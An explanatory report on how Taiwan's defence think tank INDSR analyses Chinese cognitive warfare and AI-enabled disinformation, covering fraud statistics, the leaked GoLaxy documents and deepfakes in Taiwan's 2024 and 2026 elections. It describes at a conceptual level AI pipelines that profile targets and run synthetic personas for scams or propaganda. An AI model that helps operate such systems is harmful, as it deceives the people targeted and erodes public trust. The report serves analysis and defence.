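# INDSR's work on AI-enabled cognitive warfare and disinformation against Taiwan

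## What is INDSR, and what does it mean by cognitive warfare?

The Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR) is a think tank in Taipei that studies Taiwan's defence, the Chinese armed forces and regional security. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense founded it in 2018 and pays for nearly all of its work. Most of its researchers write about weapons, alliances and Chinese politics. A few also write about how China tries to influence opinion and morale in Taiwan.

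China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. It could coerce Taiwan much more easily, perhaps without a war, if the Taiwanese public lost faith in its government, its army and the United States. People in Taiwan usually call the effort to bring about that loss of faith cognitive warfare (認知作戰), and INDSR lists it among its fields of research.

### The ministry's think tank

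INDSR grew out of an office of defence studies that the ministry set up in 2011, according to the directory On Think Tanks. It opened in its present form on 1 May 2018. The Ministry of National Defense (2018) said it had studied how leading foreign think tanks developed and needed a similar body to cope with a changing strategic environment. On the eve of the opening, Lo and Chin (2018) reported that the first head would be Feng Shih-kuan, a former defence minister, and that the first budget was about NT$125 million. Lawmakers had worried that INDSR would duplicate the existing Taiwan Strategy Research Center, so the ministry planned to shrink the center. In October, the Ministry of National Defense (2018) responded to press reports that INDSR had become a shortcut to high rank. It said it planned to select able colonels and send them to INDSR for a month's training.

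INDSR describes itself on its website as independent and nonpartisan, but its founding charter, *財團法人國防安全研究院捐助章程* (2017), ties it closely to the Ministry of National Defense. The ministry provided the NT$50 million endowment and appoints every director, and government representatives must hold at least half the seats on the board. The board chooses the chief executive, but only with the ministry's consent. The ministry removes any director who fails to follow government policy in office and so defeats the purpose of the appointment. All staff must sign a secrecy agreement and pass a security check run by the ministry.

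The defence minister personally chairs the panel that selects INDSR's directors, under the Ministry of National Defense's selection rules, *國防部辦理財團法人國防安全研究院董事及監察人遴聘要點* (2017). A vice-minister leads the group that oversees the institute, under the ministry's supervision rules, *國防部辦理財團法人國防安全研究院監督作業要點* (2018). Under the same supervision rules, the Political Warfare Bureau, the armed forces branch responsible for morale and psychological operations, vets new staff and reviews how secret each research project should be.

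INDSR also depends on state funding. In its 2025 budget, *114年度預算*, a state subsidy provides NT$180.55 million of its NT$190.85 million income (roughly US$6 million), or about 95 per cent. Commissioned studies bring in almost all the rest. This income pays for up to 90 staff. With this structure and funding, INDSR is an adviser to the ministry rather than an outside check on it, which matters when its researchers assess a threat that the ministry also has to respond to. This doesn't mean that the ministry writes their conclusions.

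INDSR has four research divisions:

- National Security Research
- Chinese Politics, Military and Warfighting Concepts
- Defense Strategy and Resources
- Cyber Security and Decision-Making Simulation

INDSR has no division dedicated to cognitive warfare. The two researchers named most often on the subject, Tzeng Yisuo and Wu Tsung-han, both belong to the cyber security division. INDSR's report on 2024 lists Tzeng as an associate research fellow and Wu as an assistant research fellow. Researchers in other divisions write about cognitive warfare when it overlaps with their own subjects. For example, Chen Ying-hsuan, of the division on Chinese politics and the military, wrote a paper on the Chinese army's recent propaganda against Taiwan that opened the January 2026 issue of *國防安全雙週報* (陳, 王 and colleagues, 2026).

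### What a biweekly paper looks like

INDSR publishes much of this work in *國防安全雙週報*, a Chinese-language biweekly on defence and security. It folded the biweekly into a series of quick commentaries in August 2023, but the biweekly had resumed by July 2025, when 黃, 舒 and colleagues (2025) published issue 92.

Issue 111 of *國防安全雙週報*, from May 2026, is fairly typical (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It covers the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, the upcoming Trump–Xi summit, a Japanese sale of frigates to Australia, AI scams, soldiers' electronics, Chinese unemployment and faked results in a Chinese province. Most of the papers are six to ten pages long. Each opens with an introduction that draws a question from a recent news event. A section on "security implications" then explains what the event means for Taiwan or its neighbours. The last section, "trend assessment", discusses what is likely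 to happen next and often includes advice for the government.

The biweekly papers have no method section and seldom need one. Their footnotes cite news agencies, official websites, foreign think tanks and company web pages. In Tzeng's paper on AI scams, four of the eleven notes cite the same explainer on a security vendor's site. A biweekly paper is best treated as a quick, informed interpretation of public sources, written for officials. Its analysis of what a development means can be shrewd, but it rarely adds new evidence, and any striking figure usually comes from another source. The main exception at INDSR is its opinion surveys, which produce new data.

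The other series differ mostly in length and audience. The special issues (國防情勢特刊) collect longer articles around a theme; INDSR published four in 2024, with 22 articles in total. The November 2025 issue, on the invasion threat and the defence budget (亓, 紀 and colleagues, 2025), has a notice on its cover restricting who may read it. Each year INDSR also publishes three assessments, on regional security, on Chinese politics and the military, and on defence technology. Its anonymously reviewed journal, 戰略與評估, publishes more academic work. The *Defense Security Brief*, written in English for foreign readers, had three issues and twelve articles in 2024. INDSR sends its publications to the National Security Council, the defence ministry and the legislature, among others.

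The 2025 budget for these publications is small. It includes NT$554,000 for the special issues and NT$497,000 for the English brief, compared with NT$6.5 million for the annual conference, the Taipei Security Dialogue.

### Work before generative AI

INDSR's researchers were studying cognitive warfare before AI systems that generate text or video became cheap and common. In a project in 2022 and 2023, they used interviews, expert panels and wargames to study new forms of war, which they divided into cyber, electromagnetic, space and cognitive warfare. A parallel project covered grey-zone conflict, meaning hostile action below the level of armed attack. Its topics were lawfare, information operations, military coercion, economic coercion and strategic communication, and the researchers planned to turn the results into response handbooks for conflicts of different types and levels. The ministry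 also commissioned a study of how well the armed forces were countering Chinese cognitive warfare after a change in their own messaging.

The most theoretical statement from this period is *How China's Cognitive Warfare Works*, published in the *Journal of Global Security Studies* in 2022. Tzu-Chieh Hung of INDSR wrote it with Tzu-Wei Hung, a philosopher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. The paper defines cognitive warfare as controlling other people's mental states and behaviour by manipulating the stimuli around them, and uses China's campaigns against Taiwan as its case.

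Hung and Hung base their explanation on predictive coding, a theory from cognitive science that the brain constantly predicts what is coming and corrects the prediction against what arrives. What a person already expects therefore matters as much as the message. A rumour about a corrupt minister will easily convince someone who already thinks ministers are corrupt, but may not convince someone who does not. Hung and Hung argued that this framework helps identify the most vulnerable audiences and explains some conflicting findings on whether Chinese campaigns work. They then used it to weigh remedies aimed at how people think or at the structures through which information reaches them.

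This seems a real improvement on treating the public as one mass that is either fooled by a story or not. But almost any communication, including advertising and teaching, manipulates the stimuli around its audience, so the definition needs something more to distinguish warfare from ordinary communication.

### What counts as cognitive warfare

Cognitive warfare, in the sense that fits most of INDSR's work, is an organised effort by a hostile state to change how people in another society perceive, trust and decide.

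Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody spreads on purpose. A cognitive warfare campaign may use disinformation, accurate news or both.

Propaganda comes closer to cognitive warfare, but a propagandist normally wants the audience to believe something. According to *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan*, an August 2026 analysis by the American Foreign Policy Research Institute, the belief itself hardly matters in cognitive warfare, and a campaign succeeds if people distrust one another, cannot decide or lose the will to fight. Tzeng needed a similar test for the paper on AI scams, published in the same issue as the one by Lee and colleagues, because swindlers and foreign propagandists increasingly share tools. Tzeng suggested distinguishing them by their aims. A swindler wants money soon, whereas some cognitive operations let discontent with the government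 and distrust of democracy build up over a long time.

True material can serve this purpose well. In April 2025 China held a large exercise around Taiwan called Strait Thunder-2025A. *從「北約」組織反制「認知作戰」淺談對我國之省思* (吳 and 林, 2026), an article by two Taiwanese officers in the navy's journal, describes how China used footage of an H-6K bomber carrying YJ-21 missiles. The aircraft and the missile both exist, and if the footage was what it appeared to be, a fact-checker would have nothing to correct. But the footage invited viewers to conclude that American forces could not intervene and that resistance was useless. That conclusion is a contestable forecast about a war, and footage of a bomber cannot show whether it is right.

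The boundary between cognitive warfare and ordinary persuasion is much harder to draw. In December 2021 a rumour spread that the United States was hollowing out TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, and would abandon the island once production had moved. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the story began in Taiwan. Media groups with ties to the Chinese Communist Party's United Front Work Department then published exaggerated versions of it. A Taiwanese voter who worries about TSMC's factories in America is taking part in politics, but someone who secretly organises the amplification of that worry for a hostile state may use the same words. The difference lies in who is behind the message and why, which the text alone will seldom reveal. INDSR has also acknowledged the danger of treating dissent as enemy action. At a forum it held with National Chengchi University in November 2024,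 participants described free speech as one of Taiwan's strengths and favoured a society with many positions, which the Communist Party would find harder to split.

### Rival definitions

吳 and 林 trace how NATO has changed its definition of cognitive warfare several times. In 2020 NATO emphasised controlling or altering how people react to information. By 2023 it defined cognitive warfare as using every aspect of cognition to disrupt, weaken, influence or change human decisions. The NATO chief scientist's 2026 report widened the definition again, to any means or technology that alters cognition and behaviour in order to affect decisions. One NATO classification also allows for drugs and gene editing, as interventions in the nervous system's inputs and outputs.

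NATO's use of "cognitive warfare" differs from Tzeng's in two ways. NATO focuses largely on decisions, often a commander's, and the attacker's aim is to make the other side decide late, badly or not at all. Tzeng focuses on public trust and how it wears away over years. NATO's concept also covers actions an alliance could take itself. In late 2025 a NATO team described cognitive warfare as gaining advantage by influencing, protecting and disrupting cognition, whereas Tzeng treats it as a threat that democracies face.

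Taiwan's own defence ministry uses the term "cognitive warfare" more broadly. Its briefing *認知作戰及爭議訊息應處作為* says the means include united front work (the Communist Party's courting of useful groups abroad), propaganda, military harassment, cyberattacks, economic coercion, lawfare and diplomatic pressure. That covers nearly everything China does to Taiwan short of armed attack. Military authors often take a similarly broad view. Chen and Lin's *中共軍演的認知作戰之探討* analyses China's 2024 military exercises as cognitive warfare, and 陳 and 鍾's *中共「認知戰」的操作與影響* places cognitive warfare within "unrestricted warfare", as a contest for control of the mind.

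INDSR's 2022 and 2023 projects used different categories. They placed economic coercion and lawfare under grey-zone conflict and treated cognitive warfare as a separate form of warfare, alongside cyber and space warfare. Chiu Chui-cheng, the minister who handles relations with China, also separated them at INDSR's *Taipei Security Dialogue 2026* (2026), where he listed cognitive warfare alongside military intimidation, economic coercion and lawfare. The government therefore has no single usage, and INDSR does not keep strictly to the narrower one either. In a paper on Hong Kong in the June 2026 issue of *國防安全雙週報* (李, 謝 and colleagues, 2026), Shih Chien-yu treats the film *Cold War* as a text of cognitive warfare.

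The narrower usage is more useful. A customs ban and a blockade rumour call for different responses, so a term that covers every hostile act does not help anyone choose one. A broad label also inflates the counts. Under the heading of Chinese cognitive warfare, the ministry's briefing sorts online discussion in 2024 into five themes, including attacks on the government and doubts about the United States. It marks between about 19 and 31 per cent of the discussion in each theme as coordinated. Some of the rest may be undetected Chinese activity, but much of it could be people in Taiwan arguing with each other.

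## How does INDSR say AI changes China's operations?

In the May 2026 issue of INDSR's biweekly, Tzeng Yisuo compares hacking, scamming and cognitive influence, all of which depend on telecoms networks. Hackers and scammers often both want personal data and money. Scammers and propagandists have different goals, but both fake something to win a person's trust and then steer what that person does. Tzeng reasons that if AI transforms fraud, it will also make cognitive warfare harder to stop.

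Tzeng expects that AI will produce false content faster than people can check it, that investigators will struggle to trace identities AI has invented, and that officials won't be able to tell quickly whether a fake account serves a scammer or a hostile state.

The most familiar problem is speed. In the time a fact-checker takes to find a claim, look up the evidence and write a correction, a model can rewrite the claim in hundreds of versions. One correction can still answer all of them, as long as someone recognises them as the same claim. Tzeng adds a less obvious worry, that AI systems may absorb fabricated material as source data. Content farms and bot networks then recycle their output, the errors multiply, and officials who rely on the tools make worse decisions.

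Tzeng writes that software can now give a fake account or website a convincing history of past interactions. He puts the price of a kit for creating a synthetic identity at about US$5, and a subscription to a language model on the dark web at roughly US$30 to US$200 a month, but gives no source for either figure. A few years ago, according to Tzeng, this kind of deception took a state-backed team, so an elaborate false identity was some evidence of a state's involvement. If the prices are even roughly right, investigators lose that clue, because people without state backing may now be able to buy such an identity.

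### From profile to conversation

Older scams relied on scripts. A gang bought customer data from an insider at a shop, bank or phone company and contacted large numbers of people. When somebody replied, staff posed as police officers or bank clerks. If the victim asked a question the script didn't cover, the impersonation could fail.

AI combines jobs that used to need separate people. Software first collects public material about the target, such as social media posts, recorded meetings and videos, and builds a profile from it. A language model writes messages tailored to the profile, while other models clone a voice or generate a face. The target's replies then go back into the system. Tzeng mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, so a fake friend can refer to something the target posted that morning. The system can also learn from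 targets' suspicions. For example, if people keep asking a supposed nurse where she works, it can prepare an answer and a staff card for the next person who asks.

An operator can use these methods for either fraud or propaganda. The same profile, face and weeks of small talk can lead up to a request for a bank transfer or a remark that the army is hopeless.

### Testing Tzeng's rule

Tzeng thinks the security services can usually tell fraud from cognitive warfare just by checking whether an operation aims to make money quickly or to build distrust slowly.

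In a hypothetical case, a fake Facebook persona named Mei-hua befriends a retired teacher. Her three-year-old account presents her as a nurse in Taichung, with photographs from night shifts and strong opinions about hospital food. After two weeks, she recommends an investment app and asks the teacher for NT$300,000 by Friday. Tzeng's rule classes this as fraud, which is almost certainly correct.

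Mei-hua might never mention money. Over eighteen months, she might complain about staffing, then conscription, then late deliveries of American weapons, usually concluding that nobody in charge can be trusted. These complaints fit Tzeng's description of cognitive warfare, but a real nurse who is tired could make them too. The rule helps only after someone has established that Mei-hua is fake, and even then a local political group might be running her.

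Timing also makes it difficult to tell fraud from political operations. TRM Labs' *AI-enabled Fraud*, a post by a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, describes "financial grooming" scams, in which swindlers use invented personas to build trust over a long period before taking the money. Until the swindler asks for money, a patient swindler and a patient propagandist can behave in exactly the same way. Some political operations are also fast, such as spreading a false rumour on the eve of a vote, which involves no money and no slow erosion.

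Tzeng sees a more serious gap, which is that a hostile state could use a lone criminal or a gang as cover to cause unrest in the short term. In that version, Mei-hua sells her investment to several thousand retired teachers and soldiers, their savings disappear, and they blame the government for failing to protect them. The scheme would look like nothing more than fraud unless investigators found out who hired the gang, which the messages and the victims' payments might not reveal. Tzeng expects human checkers to fall behind as they work through the fake websites, credentials and activities that support each persona.

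Tzeng gives no example of a state doing this. A colleague, Tu Chen-yi, describes two related cases in a paper on fake mobile networks in the October 2025 issue of INDSR's biweekly. In September 2025 the US Secret Service announced it had broken up a network of more than 100,000 SIM cards around New York. Criminals use such "SIM farms" to open fake accounts and get past text-message identity checks. The initial forensic analysis indicated that state actors had used this one to communicate with known criminals. Tu also describes six Bulgarians whom a British court convicted of spying for Russia. Neither case involves Chinese propaganda, but they make Tzeng's exception believable because they show that states share equipment with criminals and hire outsiders.

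### What the fraud figures measure

Tzeng cites several numbers to support the claim that AI fraud is growing at "astonishing speed". One is that a convincing phishing email, which tricks the reader into clicking a harmful link or giving up information, used to take 16 hours to make and now takes five minutes. Tzeng takes this comparison from a web page by Vectra, a company that sells protection against such attacks.

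The figure comes from a test by IBM's security team, which SiliconANGLE's *IBM study indicates near parity between human and AI phishing attempts* (2023) covered that October. With five prompts, the team got ChatGPT to produce a phishing email in five minutes, a task that usually takes its own specialists about 16 hours. The team sent ChatGPT's email and a human-written one to more than 800 employees each at one healthcare company. According to Futurism's *Phishing Trip*, 14 per cent clicked on the human email and 11 per cent on ChatGPT's. Employees also reported the AI version as suspicious more often.

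IBM's specialists searched public sources and built their email around a real staff wellness programme, while ChatGPT based its email on the general worries of healthcare employees. Some of the 192-fold time saving therefore seems to come from skipping the research. However, the test is three years old, and AI agents can now do that kind of research themselves. AI certainly makes the work faster, but the 192-fold figure is a poor guide to how much faster it is today.

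Another of Tzeng's figures covers a period that ended after the cited source was published. Tzeng cites a February 2025 TRM Labs report, *The Rise of AI-Enabled Crime*, for the finding that reports of AI scams rose by 456 per cent between May 2024 and April 2025. The report's online text doesn't contain the figure, which appears in *AI-enabled Fraud*, a later post that refers back to the report.

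This looks like a slip in a footnote, but the number is real. It counts reports that users sent to Chainabuse, TRM's fraud-reporting platform. Reports had already risen 78 per cent the previous year, so they grew about tenfold over two years. But TRM doesn't state how many reports there were, and growth from a small base can look enormous. People also learned to suspect AI during those years, which would increase reports even if scammers had changed nothing.

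Tzeng also repeats Vectra's claims that AI fraud grew by 1,210 per cent in 2025 and will cause US$40 billion in losses in 2027, but does not explain what the percentage measures.

If all of these figures are accurate, they show that the tools are cheap, easy to get and good enough to cheat people out of money. A Chinese agency could buy or build the same tools, which is enough to support Tzeng's general warning. But the figures don't show how many Chinese operations use AI, how many of those target Taiwan or whether any of them work. Propaganda also usually has to persuade a larger share of people than fraud does. A scammer may do very well by fooling one person in a thousand, but changing one mind in a thousand usually achieves very little unless an election is extremely close.

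### Doubt, division and proof

Wu Tsung-han thinks a propagandist may not need to change minds in that sense. Wu, by then in the division on defence strategy and resources, makes this argument in the June 2026 issue of INDSR's biweekly, in a commentary on a speech by Anne Keast-Butler, the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Like the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Wu thinks the propagandist wants doubt, anger and polarisation more than belief. AI helps by making realistic fakes cheaply and tailoring them to the fears and prejudices of separate groups.

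If Wu is right, contradictory messages can help a campaign. Mei-hua could tell one group that the army is hiding deaths from an accident, while another fake account tells a different group that the opposition invented the story. Even if a fact-check established what happened, both groups might still think that everyone lies.

This seems to describe some campaigns well, but it is hard to test. Distrust of government has many domestic causes, and if every rise in distrust counts as a success for the attacker, almost any outcome fits the theory. Wu's examples also come from a speech about Britain and Europe, where Russia is the main suspect in such activity. His argument is a reason to look for the same pattern in Taiwan, but establishing whether it exists there requires other evidence.

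Wu is more precise about attribution, or establishing who is behind an operation, and distinguishes technical tracing, intelligence judgement and legal proof. In Mei-hua's case, technical tracing might show that her account logs in through a hacked router that forty other accounts also use. Intelligence officers might combine this with an intercepted message and conclude that a Chinese contractor runs the account. To hold China legally responsible, Taiwan would have to show that the Chinese state instructed or controlled the contractor, which might require revealing the intercepted message.

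Hackers already hide behind hijacked devices, criminal groups and other proxies. Wu argues that AI makes attacks more numerous, more varied and better disguised, which widens the gap between what investigators can trace and what a government can prove. Wu does not claim that this makes attribution impossible, but it becomes politically and legally harder for a government to name a culprit, impose sanctions or ask allies for support. Wu is writing mainly about cyberattacks, but the reasoning also applies quite well to fake accounts.

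Liberty Times reported on a documentary about leaked files from iSoon, a Chinese contractor with alleged links to hackers. According to the documentary, the files included online posts that spread misinformation about a plan to bring Indian migrant workers to Taiwan. Many young women had protested against the plan after reading about it on Dcard, a popular forum. Doublethink Lab, a Taipei group that tracks disinformation, said it had found the original post. The files connect iSoon to the controversy, but they don't prove who wrote that post, since a company that monitors public opinion would also collect posts by other people.

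### Propaganda that nobody hides

The Chinese armed forces publish some material under their own name, so attributing it is easy. Chen Ying-hsuan studied this kind of material in the January 2026 issue of INDSR's biweekly, mainly on the Weibo account of the Eastern Theater Command, the part of the Chinese military that faces Taiwan. Most of the account's material used to come from central state media or be made with them. In June 2025, the command's own media centre began publishing its own videos in quick succession.

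Chen counts 18 videos from the centre over three days during the Justice Mission-2025 exercise at the end of December. They imitate the look of martial arts films, use slang from Taiwanese social media, and mix simplified and traditional Chinese characters with English. Chen finds three messages in the wider campaign: China can seal off Taiwan and strike it precisely, foreign help would not change the result, and "liberating" Taiwan is a historical duty. Chen warns that people who see such material every week may come to treat defeat as settled and stop supporting defence spending.

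AI plays a secondary part in this. Chen writes that the centre makes heavy use of it for dramatic images and special effects, but labels only one of the 18 listed items, four of which are posters, as an AI video. AI may have helped with others, but slang, editing and real footage of live fire would have much the same effect without it. Chen expects AI to matter more as the military tailors its output to different audiences. The paper has no data on how viewers in Taiwan reacted, so the effect on morale remains a forecast.

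AI is central to Tzeng's account but not to Chen's. Tzeng worries about hidden operators who talk to one person at a time, while Chen worries about an official broadcaster that wants everyone to know who is speaking.

### What the GoLaxy documents add

The most direct evidence for the kind of system Tzeng fears is a set of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University, obtained the documents, and the *New York Times* reported on them in August 2025. The documents total 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The researchers have since put them online as *The GoLaxy Documents*. Tzeng does not mention them, although they support the paper's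 argument better than the fraud figures do.

The documents are fairly clear about what GoLaxy planned. The company describes a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that can target individual social media users. The Taipei Times (2025), relaying an investigation by Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun*, reported that the system analyses people's psychology, values and way of speaking, including their dialect. It then creates a fictional character with similar traits, who can spread disinformation and argue with the target online. This is nearly the same process that Tzeng drew from fraud, in which a target is first profiled and then drawn into conversation.

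Doublethink Lab also found that the files contain a database of Taiwanese political figures, which records their party, career, home, education and religion. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the database includes President Lai Ching-te and former president Tsai Ing-wen, and that the project aimed to monitor opinion during elections and design campaigns to divide Taiwanese society.

GoLaxy's actual sales are less certain. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the company "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military, but a company has obvious reasons to make such claims to customers. *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (Schneier, 2025) notes that these firms market propaganda tools and compete for government contracts. Still, *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) found that GoLaxy had publicly listed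 security and military bodies among its clients. The study places GoLaxy in a large market of Chinese firms that monitor and steer public opinion, mostly within China.

The evidence that anyone used GoLaxy's AI system against Taiwan is even weaker. Defense One (2025) reported that the Vanderbilt researchers believed the company had launched campaigns against Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Taipei Times editorial stated as fact that a network of AI-generated bots had worked against candidates opposed to the Communist Party in Taiwan's 2024 elections. But Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems still appeared to be mostly in testing, and people still operated most of the products on the market. The editorial's claim is therefore hard to accept without a list of the accounts and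 their posts during the campaign.

Ohlberg also points out that generative AI helps Chinese firms abroad because they lack staff who write foreign languages well. This matters less in Taiwan, where Chinese operators can already write to people in Mandarin. AI would instead help them use local idiom and keep up thousands of conversations at once.

GoLaxy rejects most of this. It told the *New York Times* that it had not created any "bot network or psychological profiling" and had done no work on elections in Hong Kong or elsewhere. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) also records the company's denial that it is affiliated with any government agency. That denial is hard to reconcile with GoLaxy's origins in a state academy and its published client list. The denial about elections is harder to dismiss, because nobody has publicly matched GoLaxy's accounts to a campaign in Taiwan.

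## What happened around Taiwan's elections, and were INDSR's warnings right?

Taiwan's two biggest elections since generative AI became cheap are the presidential election of January 2024 and the local elections of 28 November 2026. AI fakes were scarce and fairly crude in 2024. By the 2026 elections, anonymous operators were posting hundreds of AI videos of politicians. INDSR's researchers were right to expect this growth. There is much less evidence that the fakes changed what people in Taiwan think. Tzeng Yisuo has also interpreted at least one fake as a message from China, though there is no public evidence of who made it.

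### The fakes of 2024

In August 2023 several Taiwanese newsrooms received an email with a 58-second recording attached. The sender promised the inside story of a US trip by Lai Ching-te, then vice-president and a candidate for president. On the recording, a voice like that of Ko Wen-je, a rival candidate, claimed that Lai's team had paid people $800 each to attend a welcome party. Ko's party denied that he had said it and took the file to the Investigation Bureau, which concluded that the voice was most likely synthetic.

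*Seeing is not believing*, Li's review for the Taiwan FactCheck Center from shortly before the vote, describes two more cases. In one, Lai seemed to praise a proposed alliance between the two main opposition parties. The forger had taken real footage of Lai saying the parties did not represent mainstream opinion, cut it to reverse the meaning, and probably used AI on the voice. Lai's lips didn't match the words. In the other, Xi Jinping appeared to advise Taiwanese voters on how to use their votes. Fact-checkers traced the pictures to news footage from 2018 and found a thin line across Xi's forehead, a sign that someone had altered the face.

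None of these three fakes has been traced to Beijing. Li doesn't identify who was behind the first two, and one of the earliest accounts to post the Xi video often mocked Xi. Li also found that deepfakes were still rare compared with "cheap fakes", such as photoshopped documents and a video about rigged vote-counting that had already circulated in earlier elections.

The evidence of Chinese involvement is stronger in two later cases. AI-generated presenters promoted *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, an e-book of allegations about the then president, and a suspected fake recording of the businessman Terry Gou circulated. Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) cites both as AI interference, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow*. The DPP was the target and so isn't neutral, but in April 2024 Microsoft's threat analysts also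 attributed the Gou recording to a propaganda group with ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

Doublethink Lab found more routine uses of generative AI in that election. Operators used it to send spam in bulk and to vary the posts and schedules of fake accounts so that the accounts looked less alike. The group also cautioned that AI-generated material does not show who created it. To identify the creator, investigators have to look at the network of accounts, how they behave and whether they connect to state media or other known actors.

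### The Wang Shih-chien video

In 2025 a deepfake circulated that showed DPP politician Wang Shih-chien travelling to China. Tzeng told the news site Domino Theory that it imitated Wang's personality and style impressively well. Tzeng saw it as a warning from China about how much its abilities had improved.

Little public evidence supports this reading beyond the quality of the video. Quality doesn't reliably show who made a video, as Tzeng's later paper on AI scams implies. A hobbyist with commercial software could have made this one from the hours of recorded speech that a politician leaves behind.

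The Wang video would also be an unusual warning, because the Chinese military usually identifies itself when it wants to frighten Taipei. After the December 2025 exercises, for example, its Eastern Theater Command released a music video, set to a Mandarin pop song, that ended with drone shots of the Taipei 101 tower and a caption about being ready to reach the city at any time. China may have made the Wang video too, but Tzeng's interpretation is a hunch.

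The origin of other videos from that winter is also unclear. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, described a boom in videos of AI-generated doctors giving advice on diet and long life, and in videos praising Taiwan's food and hospitals, sometimes with invented stories about European royalty flying in for treatment. The center had identified 56 accounts posting such videos. More than half used internet addresses in Taiwan, but they could have hidden their real locations with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another location.

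Chiu suspects that organised teams are gathering subscribers so that, during an invasion, they could tell them the government was about to surrender. That is possible, but the accounts could also be run for profit, since health tips and national pride attract clicks that earn money. Tzeng's rule can't yet classify these accounts because they neither ask for money nor spread distrust.

### A rehearsal for 2028?

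In January 2026 the National Security Bureau (NSB), Taiwan's main intelligence agency, published a report on Chinese cognitive warfare. It described a marketing company, the Wubianjie Group, that set up fake accounts on Threads and X, attracted Taiwanese followers with lifestyle posts and then switched to politics. Tzeng discussed the report with the broadcaster TaiwanPlus. According to Tuan and Gorin's summary of the interview in *Why AI-Generated Content Makes China's Influence Ops Harder to Spot*, he thought disinformation campaigns in the coming local elections might be a rehearsal for the 2028 presidential race.

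This is a sensible guess, because local elections offer thousands of contests in which to try out a message, and a failure matters little. But it is hard to see what would prove the forecast wrong before 2028, since almost anything China did in November 2026 could count as practice. In June, a cybersecurity expert had already suspected that a wave of coordinated Facebook posts was a Chinese test run for November, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (2026). If June was practice for November and November was practice for 2028, calling something a rehearsal means little more than that the operators are still active.

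The forecast would be easier for investigators to check if it specified what operators will carry forward, such as a network of accounts that survives the local elections and returns in 2028, or a type of video that they keep using because it drew viewers.

### What people found in November 2026

*九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) summarises the fullest account of the AI videos, a joint investigation by BBC Verify and the Taiwanese investigative outlet The Reporter. The two outlets found more than 500 fake videos aimed at the DPP, most of which carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. Since May 2025 the videos had drawn tens of millions of views, over half of them in the four months before the vote.

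Many simply mocked politicians. They put President Lai in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes and made Tsai dance to pop music. Others made factual claims, such as that Lai held an American green card and would flee a war, which the presidential office denied. The most widely shared one put Puma Shen's face on a man taking drugs. Shen was the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei and a long-standing critic of Beijing. Three weeks before the vote, Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) reported that fact-checkers had confirmed it was a deepfake. Shen denied the claim and took legal action.

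Taiwanese officials, meanwhile, concentrated on Threads, flagging nearly 2,700 accounts to its owner, Meta, as part of a suspected Chinese campaign, according to Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026) reports that most of the accounts were created in batches over four months, with similar Chinese names and different numbers. They posted about everyday subjects such as fortune-telling, then began attacking candidates and urging people not to vote. The NSB had described a similar pattern in January. Officials also counted about 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, with some 2.35 million comments and shares.

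三立新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, reported that security officials also blamed Beijing for content farms that published columns falsely attributed to dozens of well-known Taiwanese scholars. The *New York Times* covered Vanderbilt University research alleging that China was using AI-generated personas to promote its views before the vote, according to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026). These personas come closest to what Tzeng predicted in May. Most of the other documented material was cruder, with operators making a video or post and pushing it to everyone.

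The police figures look much smaller than the BBC's 500 videos. Five days after the vote, the interior ministry announced that police had taken on 316 cases of election disinformation and sent 188 of them, involving 249 people, to prosecutors (林, 2026, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*). Police also identified 21 deepfakes. The two sets of figures are compatible because police count cases in which somebody may have broken a law, and a video of the president in a burger uniform may well be legal.

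### How much of it was Chinese?

By 16 November, police had identified 193 Taiwanese suspects, according to *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026). Many of the people caught were local partly because police can question a suspect in Taichung much more easily than one in Xiamen. A deputy head of the police agency said it was hard to determine whether the disinformation came from China because the perpetrators used VPNs and similar methods. After the vote, investigators looked into an account that had posted purported sexual images of a candidate and traced it to addresses in South Korea, India and Singapore. Those addresses show where the rented servers were but reveal little about who rented them. This fits Wu Tsung-han's warning about the gap between tracing an operation and proving who ran it.

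It was also not obvious who benefited from some of the material. In October, posters lavishly praising Shen spread across Facebook, and a city councillor from a rival party implied that Shen's campaign had paid for them. Experts told Chew that such praise could be "fake support". Later that month, a mock film poster showed Shen's opponent, the sitting mayor Chiang Wan-an, as a gunman eliminating his rivals. Chiang's office disowned the poster and reported it to the police.

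The BBC and The Reporter offered three kinds of evidence for a Chinese link. Some accounts that shared the videos had ties to a Chinese company called Borderless, which the NSB had accused of cognitive warfare. Borderless is probably the English name of the Wubianjie Group, since *wubianjie* means "borderless". Many supposedly Taiwanese accounts used simplified characters, which people in Taiwan don't normally write, and gave locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. Finally, the accounts posted mostly during office hours.

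The office hours suggest paid staff, but those staff could work for a contractor in China or a public relations firm in Taipei, because the two places share a time zone. The characters and locations are better evidence. The company would be the best evidence, but its value depends partly on the NSB's accusation, so it isn't fully independent of the government's case. Considering all the evidence, a Chinese connection to the network that spread the videos seems likely, but who ordered the videos is a separate question.

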